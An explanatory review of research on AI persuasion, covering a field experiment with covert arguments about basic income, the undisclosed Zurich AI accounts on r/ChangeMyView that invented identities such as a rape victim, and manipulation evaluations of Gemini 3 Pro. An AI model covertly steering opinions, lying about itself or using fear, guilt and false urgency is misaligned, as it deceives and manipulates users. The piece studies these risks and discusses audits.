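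Velez and colleagues also report that people who received more hidden arguments did not change their minds more. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most openings, then compared the top and bottom thirds of the stealth group. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78. However, if every conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that.

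### Two ways to read the experiment

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. They chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to use the assistant, and altered the home screen to create more openings. They would expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

Few conversations with chatbots are about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Of these conversations, 5.75% were about politics, public policy or social issues in general, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

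A small share of conversations can still reach a large share of people. In the field experiment, basic income came up in 3.4% of conversations but reached 60% of the stealth group. If 0.5% of conversations were about elections and were spread evenly among users who had ten conversations a week, a third of those users would discuss an election within eight weeks. Election conversations are unlikely to be spread evenly, because people who follow politics closely will have more of them.

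A company might also lose customers. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 SD. But the stealth group trusted the assistant just as much and sent about as many messages. That may be because the researchers were paying them to use it, so the experiment can't show how many ordinary users would leave.

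The experiment could also understate what a determined company could do. The researchers kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion. They also did not train the models to be more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such training can add several points to the effect. A company could also steer the assistant towards biased sources, promote many policies that favour one party, and continue for years. Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information.

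An effect that is tiny for each person could matter in a close election. Among a million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is 10,000 votes, although the interval runs from 16,000 votes against the intended direction to 37,000 in favor of it. A company that didn't mind being noticed could get the same 10,000 votes if one user in 21 had an open conversation as effective as the one in the experiment. The experiment did not test whether a company could persuade that many people to have such a conversation, because the researchers assigned participants to it.

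Hidden persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it there. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. A campaign across many issues would give auditors more chances to notice it, but arguments tailored to each user's opinions would be harder to find with standard questions.

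### The missing evidence from real campaigns

If AI is as persuasive as survey experiments suggest, some of its effects should be visible outside those experiments. In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that they are not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the midterm elections, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

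This is weak evidence about conversational AI. Like any other ad, an AI-generated one can't answer a viewer's objections. Election results also depend on so many other things that no one could distinguish a 1-point shift caused by AI from ordinary polling error.

Text messages are a better test because a chatbot can hold a conversation by text. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

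If a campaign texted 100,000 voters at these rates, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay for an hour. Even if those conversations were as effective as the open chat about basic income, the campaign would gain only about 36 to 71 votes. Campaigns also use texts to record what voters care about. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the texting industry divided, with some people expecting AI to transform campaigns and others calling political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

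Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed to reach an audience, so they provide little evidence about whether their messages would have persuaded people.

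Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that AI can change opinions in experiments, but he considers persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and so is shifting a view they already hold. The cost comparison and the field experiment both support his claim about attention. His claim about existing views has less support, because most survey experiments do shift them, though they shift views of presidential candidates less than views of obscure policies.

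In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) goes further and estimates that AI's overall ability to persuade is between that of an average person and an average professional. This ability covers much more than winning arguments, including building relationships, spreading ideologies and deceiving people. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small impact in the world than to its victories over debaters and canvassers. But the impact could be small because of poor reach rather than poor ability. The difference matters for forecasting because reach could grow quickly if people started asking chatbots about politics more often, even if the models stayed the same.

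Linch also describes a case of AI persuading people outside a paid study. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. The accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of human users. They also lied. One claimed to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion won't respect research ethics either. The case shows that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment, so demand effects can't explain the result. But forum users had asked for counter-arguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

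The absence of visible effects is therefore good evidence that AI has not transformed elections so far, but it can't rule out effects of a point or two. Even with 2,566 people and several earlier measures of each person's opinion, Velez and colleagues barely detected an effect of 0.034 SD. A campaign could run a similar test by leaving a random share of voters off its AI texting list and later surveying both groups, including everyone who ignored the texts.

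### How laboratories and regulators rate the risk

AI developers have to judge a model before releasing it, when nobody knows how people will use it. In 2024 OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that OpenAI based this rating mainly on people's opinions of how persuasive the model's messages were, and such opinions rarely predict how much messages change minds.

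The Reddit experiment suggests how far off such ratings could be. Linch notes that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments, while the experiment's secret accounts, which used the same model, reached the 98th. The comparison is rough, because the accounts could invent personal experiences and the two percentiles measure different things.

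In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. It addresses persuasion instead through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The reports on influence operations come from those investigations and measure reach only for the operations that OpenAI discovers.

Google, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists it alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and describes the capability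 level for manipulation as exploratory.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind the rating of Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which secretly argued for one side. In one condition, they told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal without asking for manipulation and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with arguments for one side.

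The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They counted how often the model used any of eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They also measured whether people changed their minds and whether they acted on their final view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative technique when the researchers asked for manipulation, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but neither led significantly more people to donate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, although Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust these correlations for the number of tests. Counting manipulative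 techniques therefore can't replace measuring the effect on people.

A measure based only on what happens to people counts someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument the same as someone who gives in to false urgency. The researchers acknowledge this limitation by calling the measure "persuasive efficacy".

The model's advantage over the cards was greatest for investments and smallest for health. When the researchers did not ask the model to manipulate people, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health may have made it dull and repetitive, or that the cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other people. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on almost every measure. A rating based on one topic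 in one country could therefore be badly wrong for another topic or country.

The control group also read one-sided arguments, so demand effects should partly cancel, as in the contests between AI and human persuaders. But the results then measure only the model's advantage over a few printed arguments, which is smaller than its total effect. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, so people had no earlier opinions about them to defend.

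None of these experiments measures reach, because participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model and so all received its arguments. That requirement makes sense for testing what a model can do, but the results can't show how many people would be manipulated in ordinary use. The researchers say their tests only partly address manipulation of whole societies.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The total harm depends partly on how many people a system reaches, so regulators using an outcome-based definition have a reason to ask about reach, but the definition doesn't include a way to measure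 reach before a model is released.

Developers could estimate a deployed model's reach from how people use it. In its analysis of Claude conversations, Anthropic counted how often people discussed elections, and developers could also count how many different users do so. A risk rating could then combine the number of users, the share who receive persuasive arguments, the size of the effect on them and how much of it lasts. Each estimate would be uncertain. Outside audits would also be necessary, because a company that wanted to manipulate its users couldn't be trusted to report its own figures.

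Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so readers who treat the results as forecasts for a whole electorate will overestimate the danger of AI. The bias is large for hidden persuasion on a single issue, but smaller for people who already ask chatbots for political advice. Field experiments can lead readers to underestimate the danger if they treat eight weeks of restrained hints as the most a company could do.
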